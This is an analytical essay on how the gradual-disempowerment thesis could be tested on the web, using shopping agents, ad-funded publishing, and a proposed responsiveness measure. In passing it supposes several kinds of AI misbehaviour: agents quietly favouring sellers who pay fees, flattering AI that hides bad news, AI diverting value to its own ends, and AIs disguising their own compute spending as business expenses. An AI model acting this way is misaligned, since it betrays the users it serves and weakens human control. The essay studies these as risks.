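# Testing gradual disempowerment on the web: what would count against it, and what confounds the evidence

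## The claim about human attention and how the web could test it

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society's systems as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them step by step. It happens through separate decisions, such as a firm automating a department or a ministry letting software draft its rules, rather than through a machine seizing power. Each decision looks sensible to whoever makes it. The worry is that together they produce an economy, a culture and a state that can run without people and so have less incentive to serve them.

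That forecast about whole societies is hard to check, but the web offers a smaller version of it. People have begun to let AI read pages, compare products and shop for them, so websites may lose their human visitors well before most employers lose their human workers. If markets serve people only because they depend on them, websites that no longer depend on human readers should start to neglect what readers want. The attention claim is that web markets become unresponsive to people when they lose human attention.

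### The wider argument

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a six-step case that they first circulated in January 2025.

1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line in two ways. Explicit control consists of deliberate acts such as voting and buying. Implicit control comes from the systems' need for human labour and thought, which stops them from straying far from what workers, officials and artists are willing to do.
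3. As AI takes over the labour and the thought, both sorts of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from human preferences.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more aggressively than people did.
5. Drift in one system aggravates drift in the others. Economic power buys political influence, for instance, and friendly laws then add to economic power.
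6. If enough systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues regard that loss as effectively irreversible and as an existential catastrophe.

Implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. A government that wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who are willing to shoot, which limits what it can do even in a country without elections.

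Human attention is hard to classify as either explicit or implicit control. People choose one shop over another deliberately. But someone who idly scrolls through an article also helps fund it without meaning to influence anything, and the publisher depends on that reader much as a factory depends on its workers.

### How attention pays for web pages

Much of the open web is free to read because advertisers pay for it. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes a two-sided market in which publishers use content to attract people and advertisers pay for access to them. The paper treats impressions (how often an advertisement appears on a screen), clicks, time on site and even subscription paywalls as stand-ins for human attention.

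A site that reviews walking boots might show three advertisements to a reader who arrives from a search engine, and earn a little from each. A few readers also subscribe. The editor sees that a piece on wide-fitting boots drew twice the usual visits and commissions another. Visits therefore fund the site's pages and help the editor decide which ones to make next. The attention claim depends on this second role at least as much as on the money.

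An AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks such as comparing and buying products, can break the arrangement by requesting only a page's underlying code instead of opening the page in a full browser. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) points out that the advertisements may then never load, let alone be seen by a person.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* concludes from this that the web's whole economic structure collapses once people leave the loop. That seems too quick, because the same agents could negotiate for access and pay creators directly in very small sums, a possibility that *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* raises. Agents already make payments of that size. Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* cites a count of 68.3 million agent payments over blockchains in the third quarter of 2026,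 at about five cents each. But the total came to $3.7 million, far less than the web's advertising income.

Becoming unresponsive to readers is a different outcome from collapse, such as when a boot site closes for lack of money. A boot site has become unresponsive if it prospers by selling text to AI companies while its editors no longer check whether its advice helps people find boots that fit.

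### From looking less to getting less

The attention claim is a causal chain. People look at web pages less. Revenue then stops depending on whether they look. Suppliers adapt to whatever brings in revenue, so they stop adapting to people, and people end up with less of what they want.

Every step in that chain could fail. For example, a shop could lose a good deal of idle browsing and still depend entirely on human customers, if the people who did visit were more likely to buy. Adobe's figures, in Digiday's *Welcome to the agentic commerce quarter* (2026), show that shoppers who reached US retail sites from AI tools in September 2026 were 90% more likely to buy than shoppers from other channels. In August 2025 they had been 9% less likely.

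Suppliers might also adapt to the software a person sends. In Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), Katherine Black, a retail consultant at Kearney, expects something like an auction, in which advertisers would bid to be among the agent's options, or even to offer the lowest price. A seller who wins on price still does something for the shopper, even if the shopper never saw the listing. The final step in the argument also need not follow right away, since suppliers who stop adapting do little harm until people's wants change.

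### Three ways of losing human attention

Whether the chain starts depends on what "people look less" means, and the phrase covers three different situations. Suppose a woman needs waterproof walking boots for less than $150. A few years ago she would have searched online, read two or three reviews, scrolled past a retailer's sponsored listings and bought a pair.

Reallocated attention means that she still reads, but somewhere else. She asks a chatbot, reads its summary of the best boots and clicks through to a shop. The review sites lose her visit, although the summary may well draw on their work. Digiday's *How shoppers are adopting AI for product research ahead of Black Friday* (2026) cites a study of British Black Friday prompts, which found that blogs, news articles and comparison sites influenced chatbots' answers more than brands' own websites or retail listings did. It also cites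 a survey of 2,800 US and UK shoppers, in which the share using AI for product research rose from 6% to 13% in a year. Advertisers are following the readers, so her attention is still sold, but by the chatbot's owner instead of the review sites. One estimate put advertisers' spending on ChatGPT at $116.6 million in October 2026.

Delegated attention means that software looks and chooses for a person who set the task and pays. Now the woman gives an agent her budget, her shoe size and the use of her card, and it compares prices, checks stock and places the order. The Business Times' *Who picked this gift?* (2026) describes how a shopper like her bypasses the search engine, the reviews, the listings and the shopping cart. No person sees the banner advertisement, and the agent is not prone to impulse buying. But the woman still decided that she wanted boots, and she pays for them and sends them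 back if they leak.

Shopping agents often fail to turn a person's wish into a suitable purchase. iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) reports that Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and that only 57% of the purchases suited the user's needs. Errors at that rate make purchases a less reliable signal of what people want, but sellers can still learn from them.

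In practice, there is no sharp line between reallocation and delegation. The commerce analyst Andrew Lipsman told Marketplace that most people who shop with AI let it find products and track prices, then press "buy" themselves. But in a survey by the identity-management company Okta, reported by Digiday, 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it first.

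Activity without a person is machine activity that no person asked for, pays for or uses the result of. For example, the woman might get her boots in the spring and close her account with the agent's maker, but a faulty leftover process might keep querying boot listings every hour. A shop's pricing software could count the queries as demand and raise the price. A content generator could respond to the same traffic with forty more pages on waterproof boots, which would attract more crawlers. Because nobody wants these boots, no complaint or returned parcel would correct the mistake.

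Only activity without a person removes people altogether, and by this strict definition it is much rarer than the volume of automated traffic suggests. Bots already make up a large part of web traffic, but a bot that watches a rival's prices is run for a shop's benefit, and a bot that clicks on advertisements to defraud an advertiser is run for the fraudster's. A fall in human visits to publishers is therefore evidence only of reallocation until someone shows where the people went.

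The attention claim has a strong and a weaker version. The strong version requires activity that involves no person to grow until suppliers can sustain their businesses on it. The weaker version requires only that people delegate to agents and that sellers learn to please the agent, or the company behind it, in ways that hurt its owner. The weaker version is plausible because Meta plans to charge businesses fees on the transactions that its Muse agent carries out, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. Meta would then earn money from the sellers its agent chooses among.

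### How much people delegate so far

CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts within a month and a half of its launch in September 2026. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its rival agents, called dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026). People buy very little through these agents. Enter.co's *Compras con agentes de IA* (2026) notes that consumers placed about $20 million of agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, while Stripe's total payments over the same days of 2025 came to $40 billion. Link carries only some of the agent purchases that Stripe handles, but a broader estimate from the consultancy Bain, reported in iProUP, is also small,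 at 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value.

At that size, agents' purchases can hardly have changed what most sellers do. If the web got worse for people up to the end of 2026, something else must explain it, and reallocated attention is the only explanation within the attention claim that is large enough. Agents' purchases may soon have a larger effect. Enter.co reports that merchants on the shopping platform Shopify received 6.6 times as many orders from AI channels over the Black Friday weekend as a year before, though that figure includes people who bought for themselves after a chatbot's recommendation.

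### What a test has to measure

Responsiveness is how much supply changes when people want different things. If a wet winter sends people looking for boots with better grip, a responsive market soon supplies more of those boots and more useful pages about them, while an unresponsive market supplies the same boots and pages as before, no matter how many people need better grip.

Responsiveness is easy to confuse with quality, and it also differs from traffic and revenue. A review site can be excellent because of work it did years ago, even if it no longer responds to its readers, and a site that follows its readers closely can still publish rubbish. A shop's human visits may halve while its stock continues to track what customers want. A fall in visits therefore shows that the supposed cause is present, but doesn't measure whether the shop has become less responsive.

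The baseline for measuring a change is the level and trend of responsiveness before AI agents. The trend matters as much as the level. If review sites had already been getting slower to respond to their readers for ten years, a further slowdown at the same rate in 2027 would be no evidence for the attention claim.

A confound is another cause that would produce the same observation as the cause under test. Editors of boot sites might stop updating their pages because the readers have gone. They might also stop because a search engine changed its rankings or because shoe companies cut their advertising budgets for reasons unrelated to AI, and the stale pages would look the same.

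The attention claim could easily become unfalsifiable. If suppliers keep adapting to what people want, a defender can reply that people had only delegated their attention. If that attention really has disappeared, the defender can reply that the harm will come later. To be testable, the claim has to state in advance how much attention must disappear, which kind, and how long the effect may take. Given those terms, a market in which human attention has collapsed but supply still follows human wants would count heavily against the claim.

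### Why the web, and why only in part

The web suits such a test partly because it changes quickly. According to early Adobe data cited by Marketplace, AI referrals to retail sites on Thanksgiving Day 2026 were more than 150% higher than the year before. Anyone can also collect prices, listings, reviews and archived copies of old pages, but private companies own most of the records that would show whether a given visitor was a person.

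Firms also differ in how they treat agents, so researchers can make comparisons without running an experiment. Digiday reports that Amazon has blocked Muse from its retail site, while Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. Muse launched only in the US and Canada. If agents change how sellers behave, the change should appear earlier where agents can shop than where they cannot, although Amazon and Walmart also differ in many other ways.

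The test is partial because Kulveit and colleagues also make their argument about wages, culture and states. The woman in Ohio still has a salary, so sellers will want her money even if she stops reading reviews and choosing her own boots. The full argument extends to a world in which AI has also taken her job and she has little to spend. A web market that stayed responsive to the owners of agents would show that purchasing power can substitute for attention while people still have money to spend. It would leave open whether a government stays answerable to citizens whose taxes it no longer needs.

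If a web market stopped serving people, that would support one mechanism in the argument, that a system begins to drift when it stops relying on people. It would not show that the drift spreads from markets into politics and culture. Without that spread, the result would be a worse internet, which is far short of an existential catastrophe.

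## Two accounts of what keeps a market responsive to people

There are two main explanations of why markets respond to people. On the participation account, markets respond because they need people to work, browse and choose. On the purchasing-power account, they respond because people have money to spend, and it hardly matters who makes the products or reads the listings. Today the same people work, browse and pay, so the two accounts predict much the same thing. Their predictions differ once AI does the work and the browsing.

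### Steering an economy by taking part in it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the first version of their argument to circulate, gives the participation account. People do most of the buying and producing. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and the paper puts labour's share of GDP at around 60% for more than a century. A café customer can count on finding coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because she does work that somebody else wants.

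People sometimes steer this economy on purpose by boycotting companies, going on strike, avoiding jobs in industries they dislike and giving money to causes. AI would weaken most of these methods. A company that struggles to recruit because people find its business repugnant could use AI labour instead, and a strike puts little pressure on an employer who can replace the strikers.

Kulveit and colleagues think that deliberate steering matters less than the steering people do without noticing. The woman who buys waterproof boots for less than $150 isn't trying to influence the footwear industry, but millions of purchases like hers determine which boots factories make. People steer from the supply side too, as when a reviewer refuses to recommend a boot that leaks. Software already recommends products, trades shares and plans deliveries, but individual people still guide most economic activity,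 which makes it hard to picture an economy they don't guide.

AI could reduce this steering by taking people's jobs, and their income with them. It could also take over choices, such as which supplier a firm uses or which product a shopper sees first.

The loss might be hard to recognize. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer through shares they own, state payments or a basic income, while AI systems direct a growing part of the economy. If a household's income doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, the household could buy twice as much, but its share of the total would have fallen by nine-tenths. Economic growth would look strong. Eventually almost all economic activity might go into building computing infrastructure for purposes that mean nothing to people.

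In a worse version, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that goods which use a lot of resources might become expensive first, while entertainment might stay abundant because cognitive work has become cheap. The web is therefore an awkward place to look for this harm, since articles, videos and product guides take little besides cognitive work to produce. It could stay full of things people enjoy even as housing and electricity became unaffordable for them.

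This account also does not establish the attention claim on its own. Kulveit and colleagues attribute consumers' influence to the money they spend, and a shopper who stops looking at web pages still has her salary to spend. The attention claim therefore requires a market in which looking matters in its own right, and the obvious candidate is publishing funded by advertising.

### The attention lemons model

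*AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (Hasan, 2025) describes how such a market could fail. The name comes from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, in which buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only an average price for either. In Hasan's version, the good car is a person looking at an advertisement and the lemon is an AI agent loading the same page.

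The model has four kinds of player: publishers whose content differs somewhat, people who want something from that content, AI agents, and advertisers.

1. People decide whether to delegate. Everyone gains the same benefit from sending an agent, but each person also faces a private cost, which might be distrust or the bother of setting the agent up. People delegate if the benefit exceeds their cost. The agents' share of traffic, *a*, is therefore the share of people whose cost is low enough.
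2. Advertisers bid for views. A view by a person is worth *v* to them and a view by an agent is worth nothing. They know *a* but can't tell which views are which, so competition takes the price of a view to *v*(1 − *a*). If a human view is worth 2 cents and agents make up a quarter of traffic, every view sells for 1.5 cents.
3. People delegate too much. Someone who sends an agent saves herself some effort and ignores what the publisher loses. Hasan shows that delegation exceeds the best level for everyone together whenever *v* is larger than *m*, the profit an AI company makes on each delegation. A fee of *v* − *m* per delegation would correct this.
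4. Publishers do nothing, block the agents or charge them a toll. Blocking costs money and drives away some readers who won't come back in person. It doesn't raise the price of the remaining views either, because advertisers can't verify that this one site now has only human visitors. A toll adds income and leaves traffic as it was, so it always pays best.

Even with tolls, a publisher's income may fall below its running costs. Suppose a boot-review site gets a million page views a month and each human view is worth 2 cents. The site earns $20,000 a month if all its visitors are people, and it costs $12,000 a month to run. Without tolls, it breaks even when agents make up 40% of its traffic. Suppose also that tolls would bring in $4,000 a month, after collection costs, if every visitor were an agent. Toll income in the model grows with the square of the agents' share, so it is still small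 when that share reaches 40%, and tolls raise the break-even share only to about 44%.

The tipping point for the whole market is the agents' share at which the most resilient publisher just breaks even. Above that share, no publisher can cover its costs and the advertising market disappears. The tipping point is higher if advertisers value human attention more or publishers can collect tolls more cheaply, and lower if sites cost more to run.

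Hasan partly assumes this collapse, because the proof requires that no publisher could survive on tolls alone. If tolls on the boot site were worth $13,000 at full automation rather than $4,000, the site would make a profit at every level of agent traffic and there would be no tipping point. The model also holds each publisher's share of traffic fixed. In practice, when a site closed, its readers would go to its rivals, which would keep them open for longer.

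The lemons problem explains less of publishers' lost income than the title suggests. If advertisers could tell every agent from every person, they would pay the full 2 cents for each human view and nothing for the rest, and publishers as a group would earn the same as before. Publishers lose income because fewer people see the advertisements. Better bot detection therefore wouldn't restore that income, although it would help a site with an unusually high share of human visitors. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* predicts that advertisements won't load for agents at all, but that wouldn't change publishers' total income either.

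Two other assumptions fit badly with shopping. The agents in the model don't intend to buy anything, and Hasan acknowledges that including shopping bots would change the price of a view. An advertiser who sells boots would presumably pay something to reach an agent with a budget of $150. The case for tolls also depends on content that agents can't find elsewhere, such as Hasan's example of the methods section of a particular paper in *Nature*. Many sites publish boot reviews, so if one site charged, an agent could read another, and competition would push the tolls down.

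The model's most important limitation for the attention claim is that publishers never decide what to publish. They choose how to treat agents, and they stay open or close. The model can therefore show publishers going broke, but not neglecting their readers. People would lose something if every review site closed, but a site still open at 43% agent traffic might follow its readers' wishes as closely as before.

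Tolls might even help keep the market responsive to people. Each toll in the model is a charge per query, and a query usually starts with something a person wanted to know. A site that earned a fraction of a cent whenever an agent looked up wide-fitting boots would have a reason to write more about them. Publishers already license content to AI companies whose chatbots search the web to answer users' questions, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* describes such deals as among publishers' most viable remaining sources of income. Whether these deals gave publishers the same incentive would depend largely on the contract, because an editor couldn't learn what people had asked from a flat annual payment.

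Every agent in the model acts for a person, so the model describes delegated attention and does not apply to activity that isn't on anyone's behalf. Hasan also did not test the model on any data.

### People with money still have customers' power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that the economy would therefore stop serving them. His notes are rough, written after a couple of days with the paper, but they contain the clearest statement of the purchasing-power account.

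Davidson argues that once AI does the work, people will still hold most of the spare money, so suppliers will go on competing for it. If nobody pays the AIs, all income goes to the people who own capital. If the AIs do earn wages, companies can make more of them cheaply, and competition between them should push their pay down to roughly the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them little to spend on anything else. Even if they earned well above that, governments could tax the income at more than 50% and hand it to people.

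Davidson doesn't see why competition would force owners to give up their property. An owner can let AI run a company entirely unsupervised and still collect the profit. By the same reasoning, it shouldn't matter to a boot maker whether a person or an agent reads the listing, as long as the money is a person's.

The argument extends to culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money will still dominate demand for it. Davidson accepts that some of this material will exploit people's weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. He expects this to be partly corrected, because people who get hooked will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

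Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and that the economy he describes points strongly towards concentrated economic power. He concludes that *some* people would stay in charge. That answers an argument that all of humanity would be disempowered, but the attention claim is about web users in general. A market could respond perfectly to the wishes of a few thousand shareholders without serving most web users.

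### How agents could make markets more responsive

Economists who study AI agents have a more optimistic reason for thinking that markets can do without human attention. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, starts from transaction costs, the costs of finding prices, bargaining, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that these costs shape how firms and markets are organised. Most of the expense is people's time, and AI agents could do the same work for very little.

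An agent most obviously helps the woman who wants boots by searching for her. She gives up after two or three reviews, whereas an agent can compare hundreds of pairs. An agent is also harder to fool. Many people choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and phone companies profit from the mistake. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make fewer such mistakes and to resist uninformative advertising.

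They then argue that if agents consistently send demand to better or cheaper products, producers learn more accurately what people want. Making good boots becomes more profitable, and persuading people to buy poor ones becomes less so. They also expect firms to offer more customised products, since agents make it easy for a buyer with unusual feet to find the one seller who caters for her.

Agents might convey some wants to suppliers for the first time. A house-hunting agent could notice that its user lingers over homes with large windows near parks, and infer that she cares about light and greenery, which she may never have put into words. Agents can also haggle where people wouldn't bother. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday let in summer 2027, and carries on many such negotiations at once.

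If they are right, the attention claim is wrong about the direction of the effect. Responsiveness would rise as human attention fell, because people's attention was scarce and easily distracted, and using it took time and effort.

The chapter offers economic reasoning but little evidence about agents in real markets, and Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on welfare open. They note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making search easier, but this largely did not happen. Sellers may respond to capable agents by making prices more confusing. Making it easier to take part can also congest a market, as when AI-written job applications flood employers and make the right candidate harder to find. If an agent reveals exactly what its user wants, a seller may also be able to work out the most that user would pay.

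The purchasing-power account also assumes that producers learn from sales, a limit that matters a great deal on the web. A boot maker can learn from sales, but a free review site learns from visits because its readers pay nothing. So the account is much stronger for shops than for ad-funded pages, unless something like a toll or a subscription puts a price on the pages too. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to move towards subscriptions, and they point to a feature from the network company Cloudflare that lets websites charge AI agents for each page they crawl.

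### Agents that represent their users badly

Both Davidson and the economists need agents to pass on what people want. Davidson names the failure of this condition as one of two routes by which people could lose economic influence despite owning everything. Imperfectly aligned AIs could make more and more decisions about what to produce and what to buy, on people's behalf, without representing their interests. (The other route is for AIs to acquire property and wages of their own.)

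In Davidson's bleakest version, people have to use very capable AI to keep up with their rivals, even though it diverts more than 99% of the value it creates to its own ends. He doubts that this halfway state would last, because AI good enough to run an economy could also do years of research on alignment. It would either fix the problem or turn out to be dangerous in a more familiar way. But he found the opposing case more convincing than he had expected when he argued it as strongly as he could. Companies might sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and as a result nobody would hear bad news.

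On the web, something more ordinary could have the same effect. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's agent is convenient and has good information about the platform's stock, but it may steer shoppers towards whatever benefits the platform. Bringing their own agent may not fully protect users, since its maker could offer it free and fund it with advertising.

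*Towards an Agent-First Web* describes the conflict of interest over advertising. Publishers want agents to show their advertisements to users. The companies behind the agents earn nothing from those advertisements and would rather make money in their own way, and users would rather not see any. The paper considers sharing the advertising revenue between publishers and agent companies, or requiring agents to carry publishers' advertisements as a condition of access, much as some broadcasting rules require operators to carry certain channels. According to the paper, both would be politically difficult. Revenue sharing would also give the agent's maker a source of income other than the user.

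Jan Kulveit made a similar point in a comment on Davidson's essay. Davidson had argued that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. Kulveit disagreed, at least if "aligned" has its usual meaning of an AI that does what its developer wants and approves of. An agent that quietly favours sellers who pay a fee might be doing what its developer wants, and so be aligned in this sense, even though the shopper gets worse boots.

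Honest agents will also sometimes fail, because people's wants are often hard to describe. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which an agent can understand immediately. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the neighbours, the layout and many other things. Shahidi and colleagues warn that small errors in reporting such complicated preferences can lead to large errors in what an agent does. Boots fall in between, because size and price are easy to state but comfort is harder to describe.

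Kulveit also raised a deeper worry. Economists usually take people's wants as given, but culture forms those wants, so whoever produces most of the culture helps shape what people will later ask their agents to buy. He pointed out that people with almost no money, running anonymous accounts from India and Pakistan, can influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that people will own the AIs that make the culture. A co-author of Kulveit's answered that people already own clickbait farms, and that companies competing for clicks would set their AIs to produce whatever gets the most. That seems right on this point, since human ownership gives people the profit but doesn't stop owners from making money out of other people's weaknesses.

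### Whether people keep the money

The purchasing-power account also depends on people having money to spend, and most of them get it from work. Labour's share of US output was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the official series began in 1947, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) traces the decline back to the 1970s, so AI can't be the main cause, but further automation would begin when labour's share is already low.

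Owners could in principle make up for the spending lost when workers are displaced. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) calculates how much they would have to spend. When a firm automates a task, it saves the wage *w* minus the cost of the AI, *c*, and the displaced worker spends less at firms in the sector. To offset this, owners must spend a share of at least λ(1 − η)*w*/(*w* − *c*) of their extra income in the sector, where λ is the share of wages that workers spent there and η is the share of lost income that workers recover, for instance in new jobs.

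Suppose the wage is $100, the AI that replaces the worker costs $60, and workers spent half of their pay in the sector and recover none of their lost income. The firm saves $40 and the sector loses $50 of sales, so owners couldn't replace those sales even if they spent the whole saving there. If the AI costs only $20, they would need to spend 62.5% of the saving. Even if the AI were free, they would need to spend as large a share as the workers did, and rich people usually save a larger share of their income. The paper concludes that, under realistic assumptions, owners' spending replaces only part of the lost sales. Owners would also buy different things, since one shareholder doesn't need the ten thousand pairs of boots that ten thousand workers do.

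Kulveit's comment lists several ways people might lose their property or control of it. It is hard to buy a share of the whole economy while AI is transforming it, because the winners may not be in any index fund. Property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and redistribution also depends on the state. Income can also belong to people in name alone. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects money in the king's name, although the king no longer has a say in how the government spends it.

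Davidson didn't see why property rights would matter more than they do now. Kulveit's co-author replied that wages are a fallback. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. This is a good answer, and it applies to anyone living on dividends or state payments. The example of English kings is weaker. Another commenter objected that they didn't gradually become irrelevant and that Charles I was executed. That history looks more like a violent takeover.

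The co-author also noted that most people in the US and Canada could not then legally buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson replied that such rules would concentrate wealth among the people allowed to invest, and would hold back AIs too. His reply answers the objection to his argument about humanity as a whole, but it implies a worse outcome for the typical web user.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state funded by AI taxes to states funded by oil, which it says have little incentive to look after their citizens. It still argues that governments should tax AI, and soon, before they lose the incentive to do so. Davidson's proposal might make people less dependent on later governments. The state would give everyone a sum from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them withdraw only the returns, so the payments wouldn't need a new vote every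 year.

AIs might also come to hold money themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the A-corp, a legal form for companies run by AI, and considers the objection that AIs would end up controlling much of the economy. It answers that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that A-corps would have human owners with little reason to let an AI spend company assets on its own aims.

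However, AI systems might shift the economy even if they own no money. Kulveit's co-author suggested that they could blur the line between their own consumption and business expenses, for example by buying computing power that serves no customer. Davidson conceded that this was a distinctive way for the economy to move towards what AIs want, and that it would escape taxes on their income. Such spending is also the most plausible source of money for the strong version of the attention claim, because suppliers can't stay in business on activity that involves no person unless something pays them for it.

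### Where the two accounts part

The disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. Does attention or money tell suppliers what people want? On the purchasing-power account, a seller can ignore who reads its pages so long as it can see what people buy. On the participation account, choosing and looking do work of their own, and a market that gets only the money learns less. The answer probably differs between shops, which have sales to learn from, and free pages, which have little except visits.
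2. Do agents pass people's wants on? If they do so faithfully, the economists' case is strong and delegation should improve markets. If they serve whoever pays their makers, a seller can respond closely to agents and still neglect the people behind them. Experiments on what agents choose can test this well before agents handle much of the world's shopping.
3. How responsive was the web to begin with? Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's economy gives people much of what they want, so that there is something to lose. For anyone who thinks that attention was always a poor signal, because it rewarded whatever was hardest to ignore, losing it costs much less.
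4. How soon should the effects show? Cheaper search should help shoppers almost at once, and producers who get clearer signals should improve their products some time later. The participation account allows for the same early gains, since prosperity can hide a loss of influence, and expects the decline to follow. Davidson draws a practical conclusion from this slowness, which is that people will understand the problem better as it unfolds and can respond then. Kulveit and colleagues think that by then the people who need to respond may have lost much of their power to do so.

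## What observations would count against the claim

Kulveit and colleagues admit that gradual disempowerment is hard to measure, partly because nobody has an outside standard for how well an economy or a culture serves people. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that the idea still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, and that people might lose control in steps too small to notice until they have already handed over their authority. The attention claim is narrower, so one can state what it predicts and which results would count against it.

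### A measure of responsiveness

Let *R* be the percentage change in the supply of something divided by the percentage change in how much people want it. Economists call this kind of ratio an elasticity. If a wet winter raises the number of people who want boots with better grip by 20%, and shops then stock 16% more of them, *R* is 0.8. If shops don't change their stock, *R* is zero. For a review site, supply could be the number of up-to-date pages that test grip.

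Clicks, the obvious measure of what people want, would make this test unreliable. Suppose half of the people who used to search for boots now ask a chatbot instead. Clicks on boot pages would fall by half, even though people want boots as much as before. A shop that halved its stock would then look more responsive than one that sensibly kept its stock unchanged.

Evidence of what people want therefore has to come from a source that doesn't depend on who visits, such as surveys or purchases. But people tell interviewers that they want things they never buy, and purchases can't show demand for things that nobody sells. Asking people what they looked for and failed to find would help with the second problem.

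*R* is also unreliable when wants hardly change. If demand for brown laces rises by 1% and stock happens to rise by 3%, *R* is 3, but that value is meaningless. Large shifts in demand with causes unrelated to AI, such as a wet winter or a craze for long-distance walking, make better tests.

*R* would not detect one kind of failure. Culture helps form people's wants, so companies could persuade people to want whatever was cheapest to make and then supply it promptly, which would give the market a high *R*.

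### What each account predicts

A simple formula for comparing markets is:

*R* = *a* + *bH* + *cA* + error

*H* is the human share of visits, from 0 to 1. *A* is prior automation, such as the share of pricing and stocking decisions that software made before AI agents arrived, and *c* is the effect of that automation on responsiveness. The error term covers everything else. The constant *a* is the responsiveness a market would have with no human visitors and no prior automation.

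The dispute is about *b*, which measures how much responsiveness depends on human visits. The table uses illustrative values of *b* for a market where *R* starts at 0.8 and the human share of visits falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

| Account | Expected *b* | Illustrative *b* | *R* after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention claim | Above zero | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Purchasing-power account | Near zero while people hold the money | 0 | 0.8 |
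| Agents improve markets (Shahidi and colleagues) | Below zero | −0.2 | 0.9 |

Predicting only that *b* is above zero is too weak a test, because a *b* of 0.01 would pass even though nobody would notice the harm. Supporters of the attention claim need to name a minimum in advance, say 0.3. Opponents need a precise estimate, because failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. An estimate of 0.05 with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.15 would count against the claim, but with a range of −0.6 to 0.7 it would not count either way, because a large effect and no effect would both still be plausible.

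The purchasing-power account yields a definite prediction only where someone pays, so shops, subscriptions and pages that charge agents are a fairer test of the two accounts than free review sites. The customers must also still have incomes, because under both accounts a market would neglect people without money.

*H* also treats all machine visits alike, whether a person sent the machine or not. A better version would replace it with two shares, *D* for visits by agents acting for a person and *N* for activity without a person:

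*R* = *a*′ − *dD* − *nN* + *cA* + error

The constant *a*′ now describes a market whose visitors are all human. The weaker version of the attention claim, in which sellers learn to please agents at the expense of the agents' owners, requires *d* to be above zero. The strong version instead requires *n* to be above zero and enough activity without a person for that to matter. If *d* and *n* were equal, this formula would reduce to the simpler one.

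### Four observations that would count against it

1. Supply still follows people's wants in the markets that lost the most human visits. Suppose boot-review sites lost 70% of their readers, and their editors still published more about grip after a wet winter. Responsiveness would have survived the very thing that was supposed to destroy it. People's wants do have to change during the test, because any market can look responsive while nobody asks for anything new.

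2. Markets that lost more visits became no less responsive than markets that lost fewer. Medical researchers call the expected pattern a dose-response relationship, in which a bigger dose has a bigger effect. If markets that lost 20%, 50% and 80% of their human visits all saw *R* fall by 0.1, they probably share some other cause. A supporter could reply that the harm starts only above a threshold. That is reasonable, since Hasan's model of the advertising market has a tipping point and Kulveit and colleagues list the search for tipping points among their research priorities. But the supporter has to name the threshold before seeing the results.

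3. Responsiveness fell just as much where visits did not fall. Suppose *R* drops from 0.8 to 0.6 for boot reviews, which lost their readers, and also from 0.8 to 0.6 for reviews of climbing gear, which kept theirs. The difference-in-differences method subtracts one change from the other, and here it leaves nothing for lost attention to explain. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* gives a reason to expect such a result. It doubts that civilisation was still organised around human flourishing when AI arrived, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before. An equal decline would be weaker evidence if the same companies published both kinds of review, because a publisher that lost money on boots might cut its climbing staff too.

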